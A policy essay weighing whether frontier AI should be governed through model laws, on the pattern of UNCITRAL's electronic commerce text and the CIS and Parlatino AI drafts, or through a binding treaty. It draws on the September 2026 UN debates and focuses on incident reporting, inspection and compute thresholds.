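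Eight of the treaty's parties, including Russia, Azerbaijan and Cameroon, are not on the Model Law list. According to the UN Information Service's *El Salvador accedes to the United Nations Convention* (2025), more than 100 states use at least one UNCITRAL text on electronic commerce, whether a treaty or a model law.

Obligations under the Convention also vary, because six of its 21 parties have made declarations that limit its scope. Singapore excludes contracts for land, and Thailand excludes contracts with its state agencies. Russia applies the Convention only when the parties to a contract have agreed that it applies. Sri Lanka, Fiji and Iran exclude whatever their domestic statutes exclude, much as a legislature might fill in the Model Law's blank lists of exclusions.

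### How the text travelled

The first countries to adopt the Model Law did so quickly. UNCITRAL's list dates 22 national laws to 2002 or earlier, and the true number is higher because the list gives only the latest law for some countries. Singapore, for example, appears under 2010, although it passed its first act in 1998. US states were faster still, with 23 adopting their uniform act within a year and a half of its completion in July 1999.

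The Model Law often reached a country through intermediate texts, each of which kept the common principles but added changes. The US drafters worked from the Model Law and from a draft Illinois statute. The American and Canadian acts then influenced the 2005 Convention, and Australia and Singapore later adapted their laws to it.

The secretariat also helped governments directly. eTrade for all's *UNCITRAL* presents Bahrain's 2002 law as an early result of joint work with UNCITRAL. It also describes similar work with the commerce ministry of Kiribati, whose law dates from 2021. Many recent enactments come from small or developing countries, such as Eswatini, Timor-Leste and the Marshall Islands. A ready-made text is probably most useful to a ministry with few drafters, though nobody has compared countries that received help with countries that did not.

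Regional bodies also encouraged their members to legislate. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed in 2000 to build a common legal framework for electronic commerce and began a project on it in 2004. According to Lambert, the project based its guidelines for contract law on the Convention, although only two of ASEAN's ten members at the time had signed it. The Commonwealth (2025) has since issued its own model law on digital trade, which covers electronic communications, signatures and trade documents.

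Regional coordination has not worked everywhere. UNCITRAL observes in slides that many countries in the Central Asia Regional Economic Cooperation programme have passed electronic commerce laws, but based on different models that often address national rather than international needs.

### When a treaty requires consistency with a model law

The Model Law is not binding in itself, but trade agreements have made it partly binding. The best-known clause is article 14.5 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which eleven Pacific countries signed in 2018. According to a summary by the law firm Carey, each party must maintain a legal framework for electronic transactions consistent with the principles of the 1996 Model Law or the 2005 Convention.

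Other agreements contain the same duty. The wording is almost identical in the UK–Australia agreement (Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Digital Trade*) and in the agreement between Singapore and the Pacific Alliance, a Latin American trade bloc (Government of Peru). The UK–India agreement refers only to the Model Law (India's Department of Commerce, *Digital Trade*, 2025). The UK has therefore promised Australia and India that its law will respect the Model Law's principles, although UNCITRAL lists the UK's territories and dependencies, but not the UK itself, as having enacted legislation based on the text.

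These clauses came too late to explain the first wave of adoption. *Electronic Commerce*, a survey by Japan's trade ministry (METI), traces electronic commerce chapters in trade agreements to a February 2003 agreement between Australia and Singapore. By then, both countries and more than twenty others already had laws based on the Model Law.

The CPTPP clause did not add any of its eleven original members to the list either. Eight of them, including Mexico, New Zealand and Viet Nam, had relevant laws years before they signed. The other three, Chile, Japan and Peru, accepted the duty and are still not on the list. The clause requires consistency only with the Model Law's principles, so they can comply without enacting it.

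The clauses may still have encouraged later laws. Castellani has advised countries hoping to join trade agreements to take note of these provisions and respond, according to ASEAN Access' *UN highlights importance of enabling legal environment to benefit from FTAs*. A government that followed this advice would legislate before signing an agreement, so the dates alone would not show the agreement's influence. Sixteen of the national laws on UNCITRAL's list date from 2019 or later, but the list does not record why any country acted.

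The clauses clearly make it harder for countries to abandon the Model Law. A CPTPP member that repealed its law based on the Model Law without an adequate replacement would breach the agreement. Treaties therefore contributed to the Model Law's spread, mostly by securing laws that countries had already passed voluntarily. They secured only the principles, on which national laws already largely agreed, and a country could probably satisfy the clause with a signature rule as strict as Macao's.

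### What nobody has measured

The main databases record whether a law exists. UNCTAD's tracker shows whether a country has passed or drafted legislation. The European University Institute's database records whether each country drew on the Model Law and signed the Convention. According to UNCITRAL's *Summary of Webinar "Paperless trade and trade digitalization"*, the World Bank has collected 13,000 data points on digital trade rules in 121 countries, including which rules exist and what effects they have. In 2024 UNCITRAL's member states asked the secretariat to survey how far they had put UNCITRAL texts into domestic law, and the secretariat sent governments a questionnaire.

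No published study appears to have compared all 171 enactments with the Model Law article by article. Existing comparisons cover one region, a dozen large economies, or a single statute in detail. They show that what counts as an "enactment" ranges from Australia's near-copy of article 7 to Macao's certificate requirement, but not how many laws are close to either one.

Legal effect is even harder to measure. UNCITRAL's CLOUT database contains court decisions on the Model Law, which can show how a particular judge applied an article, but the disputes that reach court are unusual. To find out how often courts agree, researchers would have to ask lawyers in many enacting countries about the same set of facts, such as the typed name on the chair order.

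Less is known about practice, such as how many banks still ask for ink signatures. Data on what firms accepted before and after enactment would help separate the law's effect from the internet's.

The largest unknown is what these countries would have done without a model. Dozens of states that are not on the list also passed laws on electronic transactions, and the EU adopted much the same ban on discriminating against electronic contracts through its own directive. Perhaps the Model Law saved many parliaments time by giving them a rule they would soon have written anyway. It may also have kept them from writing incompatible rules, but the count of 88 states is not enough to establish which of these happened.

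## The case for a model law on frontier AI

A model law on frontier AI could be worth writing even if the laws based on it differed as much as the signature rules of Macao and California do. Its supporters have to show that legislatures would use the text, and that the resulting laws would be better drafted and more alike than laws that legislatures wrote alone. The 88 states on UNCITRAL's list are good evidence that legislatures will use a recommended text. They are weaker evidence that legislatures would use one on AI safety, because the 1996 Model Law removed obstacles to business, whereas rules on frontier models would impose new duties on businesses.

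### What the form offers

Suppose a model law requires developers to report the theft of a frontier model within three days. The first country to enact it would have a working rule without waiting for others to ratify anything. If a treaty on frontier AI took as long to enter into force as the 2005 convention on electronic contracting, any model that was at the frontier during the negotiations would be long obsolete by then.

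A government also gives up little sovereignty by enacting a model law. Many governments see advanced AI as a matter of industrial policy and national security, and will hesitate to give other states a legal right to object to how they regulate it. Enacting a model law gives no such right. The Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (IPA CIS) drafts model laws for a group of former Soviet republics. In June 2026 one of its officials, Ivan Mushket, defended model laws on similar grounds, saying the group had developed a common legal language that respects national sovereignty while promoting closer cooperation (IPA CIS, 2026). The drawback is that a government can use its freedom to change the text to drop whichever duties its own developers dislike most.

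Countries also differ in who could oversee AI developers. One may have a government institute that can test whether a model helps people build biological weapons, while another has only a telecommunications regulator with no AI specialists. A model law could require developers to submit the same test results in both countries and let each country choose the authority that receives them.

Where countries disagree about a rule itself, the drafters can make it optional. UNCITRAL did this in its 2024 model law on automated contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025). Delegates disagreed over a rule confirming that a contract stays valid when a computer carries it out. Some thought the rule useful, especially for "smart contracts" that run as computer code. Others said it might imply that such contracts would otherwise be invalid. UNCITRAL printed the rule in square brackets and noted that states may enact it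 if they wish.

States and provinces cannot normally join treaties, but they can enact model texts. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a model bill on frontier AI for American states. The bill treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, so that people harmed by the model could sue under the state's product liability law. To decide whether the model was defective, a court would consider the developer's safety and security protocols, its means of controlling the model and its testing before release. A state could pass the bill under its existing powers without waiting for Congress, although a later federal law might displace it.

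The argument about drafting capacity is probably stronger for AI than it was for electronic commerce. A ministry writing a frontier AI bill has to define the models it covers, list the incidents that developers must report and decide which test results to keep secret. Few ministries employ anyone who has done this before. The Regulatory Institute's *Model law on artificial intelligence* aims to make this work easier for officials and parliaments. It describes AI as well suited to a comprehensive text because there is no older legislation to work around.

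The CIS countries show why a ministry might want a model law. Tereschenko and Tokolov (2025) reviewed these countries' laws in *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies* and found rules only on individual issues. Kazakhstan, for example, had defined the operator of a national AI platform, and Kyrgyzstan had listed AI as a creative industry. Even the definition of AI varied from country to country. Tereschenko and Tokolov concluded that a model law would give national parliaments a basis for comprehensive regulation.

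Finally, the sponsor of a model law can revise it without reopening a treaty. A group of Chinese scholars published *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (April 2024) and had a third version ready 14 months later. Being able to revise the text could matter for a compute threshold, since a figure such as the EU's 10^25 operations may soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones trained more efficiently. A legislature could let a minister update the figure by regulation, so that its statute keeps up with new editions.

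### A thin literature and a growing pile of drafts

Scholars have written little in defence of the idea. Later work on global AI regulation credits DiMatteo, Poncibò and Cannarsa (2022) with suggesting, in *AI and the Law*, that an international regime could supply model laws as a first step towards greater harmonisation. Their chapter is the last in a Cambridge University Press handbook on AI. The chapter's published summary is about how AI challenges legal systems and does not mention model laws. Nobody appears to have developed the suggestion into a full international proposal for frontier models, with draft articles and an account of why states would enact them.

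Much more work has gone into drafting than into theory. The Chinese scholars' second version proposed a "negative list" of AI activities that need a licence, and a register for others. It also set out the duties and liabilities of developers and providers. The scholars issued the third version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (2025), in several languages and presented it as both a regulatory template and a contribution to global AI governance.

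Other drafts deal with narrower problems. Peralta, Velasco and Cassuto wrote *Model Law on Artificial Intelligence and Crime* (2026) for EL PACCTO 2.0, a programme that the European Union helps to fund. ASEAN Parliamentarians for Human Rights, a network of South-East Asian legislators, published *AI & Human Rights* (2026), model legislation against uses of AI such as mass surveillance and election deepfakes.

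Texts adopted by intergovernmental and interparliamentary bodies are better evidence of demand than the number of drafts, since anyone can publish a draft and call it a model law. These bodies also have a direct route to national legislatures. The CIS Assembly, the Latin American Parliament and UNCITRAL have each adopted or issued a model law that covers AI.

### The CIS text

The CIS Assembly adopted its Model Law on Artificial Intelligence Technologies on 18 April 2025. Speakers of parliament from eight countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, attended the session and also adopted model laws on subjects including radioactive waste, property valuation and betting. According to IPA CIS's *Heads of CIS Parliaments Adopted Number of Documents at 58th Plenary Session* (2025), the session brought the Assembly's total to 714 model laws and other documents, and the new ones would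 go to member parliaments for implementation. An assembly that adopts so many texts does not ask much of its members with each one, so the vote is weak evidence that any of them planned to enact the AI law.

The Assembly did not name the drafters in its announcement. The best account of the contents comes from Tereschenko and Tokolov, who work at two institutions under the Russian government. They analysed the draft, which the Assembly may have changed before adopting it.

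The draft covered AI from research and development through testing, certification, sale and use to disposal, excluding only military and defence systems. This appears to include the training and evaluation of frontier models. But Tereschenko and Tokolov found almost no provisions on the individual stages, so a developer would have known that the law applied to a training run but not what it required.

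The draft also defined developers, producers, owners, operators and users separately, but gave researchers, developers, producers and funders a single list of obligations. An investor who paid for AI research would have had to manage risks at every stage of the technology's life and ensure the "maximum security" of people, society and the state. Tereschenko and Tokolov argued that investors cannot do these things and that the law should assign each duty to a party able to perform it. Otherwise, they said, it would be harder to establish who is liable when something goes wrong.

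They themselves preferred a narrower law. They thought existing civil law and technical regulations largely sufficed for AI research, and that the only reasonable addition for design and development was a ban on technologies that are incompatible with security requirements, carry high risks in use or fail to uphold human rights. Such a ban might cover a dangerous frontier model, but someone would first have to establish that the model was dangerous. The draft largely left how to establish this to future technical standards, including one for classifying AI technologies and another for managing their risks.

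An earlier CIS text, the Assembly's 2023 model law on digital health care, comes closer to an incident rule. Under it, a public authority monitors the safety of medical AI by logging unwanted responses and any circumstances that endanger patients or staff. A legislature could adapt this for frontier models, but it would still have to decide which events a developer must report and how soon.

No national statute is known to derive from the AI text, though one could exist without anyone outside the country having noticed the connection. In June 2026 Andrey Klishas, who chairs the constitutional law committee of Russia's upper house, was still stressing the importance of assessing how CIS model laws are implemented.

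### The Latin American text

The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament, or Parlatino, is a regional assembly of national parliaments. Its committee on education, science and technology decided unanimously to draft an AI law in September 2023, during a summit of parliamentarians in Montevideo. Parlatino's *Ley Modelo de Inteligencia Artificial para América Latina y el Caribe* credits nine people with the work, including a Cuban and a Uruguayan parliamentarian, two staff of UNESCO's science office and several academics. None is listed as working for an AI developer or a body that tests frontier models.

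The result has 13 articles and a long conceptual note, which article 2 makes an inseparable part of the law. The note discusses what intelligence is, starting with the word's Latin origin, and reports that an internet search for "mind" on 5 January 2024 produced 1,580 million results. Its more practical part collects ethical principles from UNESCO and other sources.

Most of the articles concern individual rights and public administration. People would have a right to human review of automated decisions that affect their rights, and a right to compensation for harm from AI. Other rights are only loosely connected with AI, such as the right to disconnect from the internet and the right to decide what happens to one's online accounts after death. The government must name a competent authority, which would run training programmes, issue regulations and punish breaches. Each country would choose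 its own authority and set the procedure for penalties.

Supporters of model laws want this local flexibility, but the text leaves so much open that two countries could enact it and end up with laws that have little in common beyond the list of rights. It also does not require anyone to give notice of a training run, test a model for dangerous abilities or report an incident.

Frontier AI does appear in the conceptual note, which reproduces the 23 Asilomar principles from a conference the Future of Life Institute organised in California in January 2017. One principle calls for strict safety and control measures for AI systems that can improve or copy themselves in ways that rapidly increase their quality or number. Another calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Since the note is part of the law, a regulator in an enacting country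 could cite these principles when writing detailed rules. But a developer could not tell from them whether its model counted as self-improving or what measures were strict enough.

No country is known to have enacted the Parlatino model law either, but it has had some influence. In April 2026 Parlasur, the parliament of the South American trade bloc MERCOSUR, adopted a recommendation on the ethical use of AI. *Uso ético y responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) cites the Parlatino law for a list of ethical problems, including bias and the difficulty of explaining AI decisions. It also repeats the law's article on the competent authority almost word for word, changing "each country" to "each member state". The copying shows that legislators found the model useful, but the recommendation is addressed to MERCOSUR's governing council and does not bind companies.

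### UNCITRAL's text on automated contracting

The third text is much more precise but covers much less. It began in 2018, when Czechia proposed that UNCITRAL's secretariat monitor legal developments on smart contracts and AI. The Commission gave the subject to its electronic commerce working group in 2022 and adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting by consensus in July 2024. The UN General Assembly endorsed it without a vote that December, in *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). Two years from working group to adoption is quick for an international text, but adoption came six years after the first proposal, so a model law is not necessarily a fast response to new technology.

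The ten articles of the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting apply when a computer system makes or carries out a contract without a person having to review each step. They cover simple programs that always give the same output for the same input, as well as AI systems whose output nobody can predict exactly. UNCITRAL left the words "artificial intelligence" and "autonomous" out of the articles, partly to avoid implying that a machine has a will of its own. Under article 5, the lack of human review or intervention in making a contract is not by itself a ground for denying its validity. This extends the main rule of the 1996 Model Law from electronic messages to automated contracts.

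The harder question is who is responsible for what the system does. Suppose the hotel uses an AI system for its purchasing, and the system orders 2,000 chairs from the furniture maker for $120,000 when the hotel wanted 200. If the two firms have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose order it is, that procedure applies under article 7. Otherwise, article 7 attributes the order to whoever uses the system for purchasing, which here is the hotel. The hotel cannot disown the order merely because the result was unexpected.

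Article 8, which UNCITRAL offers for states that want a specific rule on unexpected actions, may still protect the hotel. The furniture maker cannot rely on the order if the hotel could not reasonably have expected it and the furniture maker knew, or should have known, that the hotel did not expect it. A furniture maker that has sold the hotel about 200 chairs every year should probably have suspected a mistake. If the system had ordered 230, the furniture maker would have had no reason to ask. If the system had placed wild orders before and the hotel had kept using it, the hotel could reasonably have expected another, so the order would stand. The firms can also agree on a different rule in advance.

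In *From Code to Consent*, Kern explains why traders want countries to agree on when orders placed by AI systems are binding. If a company's AI system orders parts from abroad, the order may bind the company under its own country's law. But if the seller's law does not recognise declarations by autonomous systems, the seller may be able to deny that it is bound. Even if both countries recognise such orders, one may enforce an unexpected order that the other treats as invalid. Buyers and sellers are better off knowing in advance whether they have a contract.

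None of this makes the AI system safer. Article 2 leaves the "design, commissioning, operation or use" of automated systems to other laws. According to the guide, commissioning includes training and testing, so UNCITRAL left these out deliberately. Article 9 preserves other laws that require people to disclose information about a system, but it creates no duty to report incidents. The ten articles establish no regulator, licence or penalty. If the hotel's purchasing system helped somebody break into a bank, this law would add nothing to the criminal law.

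The Model Law on Electronic Commerce is limited as a template for frontier AI rules because UNCITRAL's job is to remove legal obstacles to international trade (UN Information Service, 2024). Its drafters could assume that every country already had contract law, and they only needed to keep automation from disrupting it. Many countries have no comparable law on frontier AI, so the drafters of a model law on frontier AI safety would have to write the duties themselves.

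No legislature is known to have enacted the automated contracting text, which is not surprising after two years. UNCITRAL lists only 13 states with laws based on or influenced by its model law on electronic transferable records, nine years after adopting it. The most likely route for the newer text may be the Commonwealth's 2025 model law on digital trade, which contains rules on automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* says the law is meant to make UNCITRAL's newer model laws easier for Commonwealth countries to adopt. So far, both the UNCITRAL and the Latin American texts have most clearly influenced other non-binding texts.

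### Countries without a frontier developer

Even an excellent model law on frontier AI might be enacted mainly by countries with few or no frontier developers. The 1996 Model Law was useful wherever it was enacted, because every country has traders who send emails. Frontier developers are concentrated in a few countries, above all the United States and China, which have enough lawyers to write their own rules. If sixty other countries required developers to notify an authority before a large training run, the requirement might not apply to any run.

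This objection is strong, but large countries borrow more than it implies. The committee that wrote the American uniform act on electronic transactions had skilled drafters, yet it took the act's scope from UNCITRAL. American states also copy model bills, which is presumably why the Future of Life Institute wrote one. Some of these states host leading developers and already have laws on them. The Chinese scholars' draft, however, came from a country with leading developers, and its drafters hope to influence legislation elsewhere, so a host country may be more interested in supplying a template than in using one.

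Supporters of a model law can also reply that developers sell their models in the other countries. Suppose thirty of these countries each write an incident law. One requires a report within a day of any serious cyberattack involving a model, another within two weeks and only if somebody dies, and each has its own form. A developer would need thirty procedures, and it might leave the smaller markets or report as little as it can. If all thirty enact the same text, the developer can send them all one report, and their regulators can compare what they receive. Small countries gain the most, because they can ask for a report that the developer already prepares for larger markets.

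The reply works best for incident rules, since the harm may happen in the country that wants the report, and its authorities have an obvious reason to ask. It also works reasonably well for evaluation. A country that cannot test a frontier model itself can require the developer to hand over results before offering the model to the public, and a developer would find it harder to refuse 30 countries that agree on which results they want than to refuse one. But all 30 would have to keep the requirement. A developer could offer one of them early access to a new model in exchange for an exemption, and a model law would give the other 29 no legal ground for complaint.

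The reply is weak for training rules. A country with no large data centres cannot inspect or stop a training run. It can refuse to admit the finished model, but by then the developer has already taken whatever risks the training involved. Even a refusal may have little effect if the developer has published the model for anyone to download.

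## The case for a binding treaty

Only a country that hosts large data centres can open them to inspectors or stop a training run inside them. Supporters of a treaty want these countries to promise other states that they will control their developers, and to let those states check that they do.

### What a treaty could add

Suppose two countries each host a leading developer and are willing to ban training runs above 10^27 operations until an outside evaluator has approved the developer's security. They could both enact the same article of a model law. But if the first country's developer then threatened to move abroad and parliament raised the limit to 10^28, the second country would have no legal complaint and might learn of the change from the news. Under a treaty, raising the limit would be a breach, and even a lawful exit would normally require notice, giving the second country time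 to respond. This assurance matters most when following a rule burdens a country and others might cheat.

A treaty can also oblige a country to admit foreign inspectors, and settle in advance which sites they may enter and how they must protect trade secrets. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff compare a government's records of its nuclear material with what they find on site. Inspectors of frontier AI might count the chips in a data centre, compare its electricity use with the developer's declared training runs, and repeat some of the developer's tests. A statute based on a model law could also invite foreign inspectors, but parliament could withdraw the invitation at any time, including to conceal a violation.

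Nuclear treaties are only a partial guide to regulating AI. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of treaty design for AI, Villalobos and Maas complain that many proposals for new AI institutions rely on superficial analogies and say little about how the treaty itself would work. Uranium is scarce and inspectors can weigh it, whereas a trained model is a file that somebody can copy in hours. Inspectors would probably find it easier to check a large training run than to track where the model went afterwards.

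A treaty can set up a permanent body with its own staff and budget. If thirty countries enacted the same incident-reporting law, each country's authority would hold only part of the evidence. An AI agent might break into a hospital network in one country and a bank in another, and neither authority might notice that the same model was responsible. A shared secretariat could match the two reports and warn the other countries. Countries could arrange this informally, but without binding rules on secrecy they would be slower to share details of a stolen model.

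Finally, a treaty can press countries to join by restricting trade with those that stay out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bars parties from importing those chemicals from non-parties, so manufacturers in those countries lose customers. Parties to an AI treaty could refuse to sell advanced chips to non-parties or to admit models trained there. This would work only if the members controlled something that outsiders needed. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands would bring some leverage. But a group of smaller countries probably could not use it successfully against the United States or China.

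### A convention first and protocols later

Countries can agree on all of this in stages. Villalobos and Maas examine the framework convention, a usually multilateral treaty that starts a two-step regulatory process. States first accept general obligations, leaving open much of what these require and how to carry them out, and then settle the details in later treaties called protocols. Villalobos and Maas contrast this with a piecemeal approach, in which states negotiate separate treaties on single issues and no continuing process follows.

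The ozone treaties show how the steps fit together. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states promised to take "appropriate measures" and share research, but did not agree to cut any chemical. They also agreed to meet regularly and set out a procedure for adopting protocols. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals by 1999. The parties can vote by qualified majority to tighten the timetable for a chemical the protocol already covers, and the change binds all of them without new ratifications. To add a chemical, they need a formal amendment, which binds only the states that accept it.

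An AI protocol could treat compute thresholds in the same way. If developers learned to train dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the parties could vote to lower the threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, and every party would have to apply the new figure. A treaty with this procedure might keep laws up to date better than a model law would. But each government would have to let a majority of other states decide which of its companies to regulate.

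The same design has done less for the climate. States adopted a framework convention in 1992 and agreed on binding targets for richer countries five years later, in the Kyoto Protocol. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and it did not enter into force until 2005.

Villalobos and Maas warn that a framework convention on AI could be ineffective, as many earlier ones were. They recommend a hybrid that covers a wide range of AI issues but also contains specific obligations, and ways to carry them out, wherever states already agree. Such a convention might oblige every party to pass on reports of stolen models within three days, while leaving evaluation and training to later protocols. This would avoid years of empty promises, but only if states can agree on at least one specific obligation.

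### What leaders asked for in September 2026

The UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026 was a recent test of how much they agree. Speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the best-known appeals were more cautious about a treaty than some news coverage suggested.

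Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly on 26 September that states must explore every option, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) covers the speech, though its headline goes further than the minister did. He also said that the world may need an institution to set common technical standards for AI, and gave the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union as examples. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake. President Erdogan of Türkiye asked for a common international legal framework.

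Finland and Norway had published a joint appeal five days earlier. Garekar describes it as a call for binding international government oversight, but the text, which is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains neither the word "binding" nor the word "treaty". It doesn't ask for binding national oversight either. The signatories make three requests:

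- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation.
- Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

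The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies, and the text does not specify who would make the testing mandatory. The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. By 25 September the number of countries had reached 26, not including the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

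The UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September. It heard from Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and from the heads of two frontier developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio called for frontier AI licensing. He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026). Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators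 to warn one another.

Amodei came closest to describing a treaty. Xinhua reports that he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed a system that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. He wanted common testing standards and a way to notify other countries of incidents that affect global security.

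Much of this could go into a model law, because a legislature can enact a common definition of an incident, a testing standard or a licence without any promise from other states. Verification between states and a duty to warn other governments do need such promises. Incident reporting appears in the Finnish and Norwegian appeal and in all three speakers' requests, so it is the best candidate for the specific obligations that Villalobos and Maas want in a convention.

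### The Council of Europe's convention

One treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Only the EU had ratified it, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May.

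According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention takes effect at least three months after five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification would not count toward those three. The convention therefore cannot enter into force before 2027, and entry into force that year would require four more ratifications soon.

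The convention would also do little about frontier models. Under article 3, parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside its scope altogether. Most training runs would be exempt too, because the convention does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

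The convention's duties on companies vary by party. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party may apply the main chapters or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU have chosen the main chapters, which the EU will apply through its existing AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. These governments have about as much freedom as a legislature enacting a model law, so the fact that a treaty is binding is weak evidence of how much its parties have promised.

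### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets with little or no human control, show how a few states can delay many others. Governments hold the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. The convention uses the two-step design, with a general main text to which states have added protocols on particular weapons, including one that bans blinding lasers.

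An expert group worked on autonomous weapons for three years and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In November seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

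The UN talks on killer robots ended before dawn on Saturday, 21 November. Delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to go on talking for the 14th year.

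The parties to this convention decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. They could have chosen otherwise. The Accra Convention, for example, allows amendments by a two-thirds vote. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines avoided the problem by leaving the consensus forum and negotiating a separate treaty, which they opened for signature in 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

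### What Washington and Beijing have said

The US government has repeatedly rejected global rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged governments to approach AI mainly as an opportunity. He offered partnerships among free-market economies as an alternative to global rules, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

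Kratsios repeated the refusal at the Security Council meeting in September 2026, saying that worries about losing control of AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a new global governance structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

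China has been more open to international rules, though its public statements commit it to little. It is "not opposed to international oversight" within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that its ambassador, Fu Cong, called at the Security Council for solidarity and for giving equal weight to development and security. Neither position is an offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Nobody can tell how far Beijing's support for oversight goes until it faces a draft that would require such inspections.

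The two governments can still agree on some things. The Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow deal between them on AI incidents among the developments of that September week. The deal suggests that Washington objects to global institutions more than to international arrangements in general, and it is another sign that incident rules are the easiest place to start.

### What politics blocks and what a treaty cannot do

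People who say a treaty cannot control frontier AI may mean governments will not agree to one, or that it would fail even if they did. The American refusal is a political obstacle, and a later administration could reverse it. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024, under President Biden, a year before Kratsios rejected global governance. A president who wanted a treaty would normally still need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, a more durable political obstacle. Negotiators elsewhere can choose not to adopt the consensus rule used in Geneva.

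A treaty would have other limits even if every government were willing to negotiate. It would not bind states that stay out, and parties could leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Most parties would also have to pass statutes before they could fine a developer or revoke its licence, so a treaty on frontier AI would need national laws much like those a model law would supply. A treaty can give inspectors the right to enter a data centre, but neither a treaty nor a model law can give them a reliable test for a dangerous model if researchers have not invented one.

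A model law has limits that no change of government would remove. Drafters could copy one useful feature of a treaty by providing that a statute takes effect only when, say, five named countries have enacted the same text. No country would then have to apply the rules before the others did. But any of the five could still repeal its statute the next year, and a binding promise not to do so would itself be a treaty.

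The case for a binding treaty is therefore stronger in principle than the record so far suggests, but weak for the next few years. A treaty that the United States refuses to join would not cover many of the leading developers, and the Geneva talks alone will run until 2028. Supporters need to propose something governments can do in the meantime.

### A step towards a treaty or a substitute for one

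A model law could be an interim step toward a treaty. Villalobos and Maas want a convention to contain specific obligations from the start, but only where states already converge, and a model law is one way to produce that convergence. If forty countries had enacted the same definition of an AI incident, negotiators could copy it into a treaty instead of arguing over a new one. Regulators would also have learned which incident reports were useful. The 1996 Model Law led to a treaty in roughly this way, with the 2005 convention adopting much of its content.

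That precedent also supports the opposite worry, since few countries that already had satisfactory laws went on to join the convention. A government that had enacted a model law on frontier AI might likewise tell voters that it had dealt with the problem. Developers that had paid to comply might lobby against further rules. Governments opposed to binding rules could also endorse the model law to reduce the pressure on themselves, since endorsement would require almost nothing of them.

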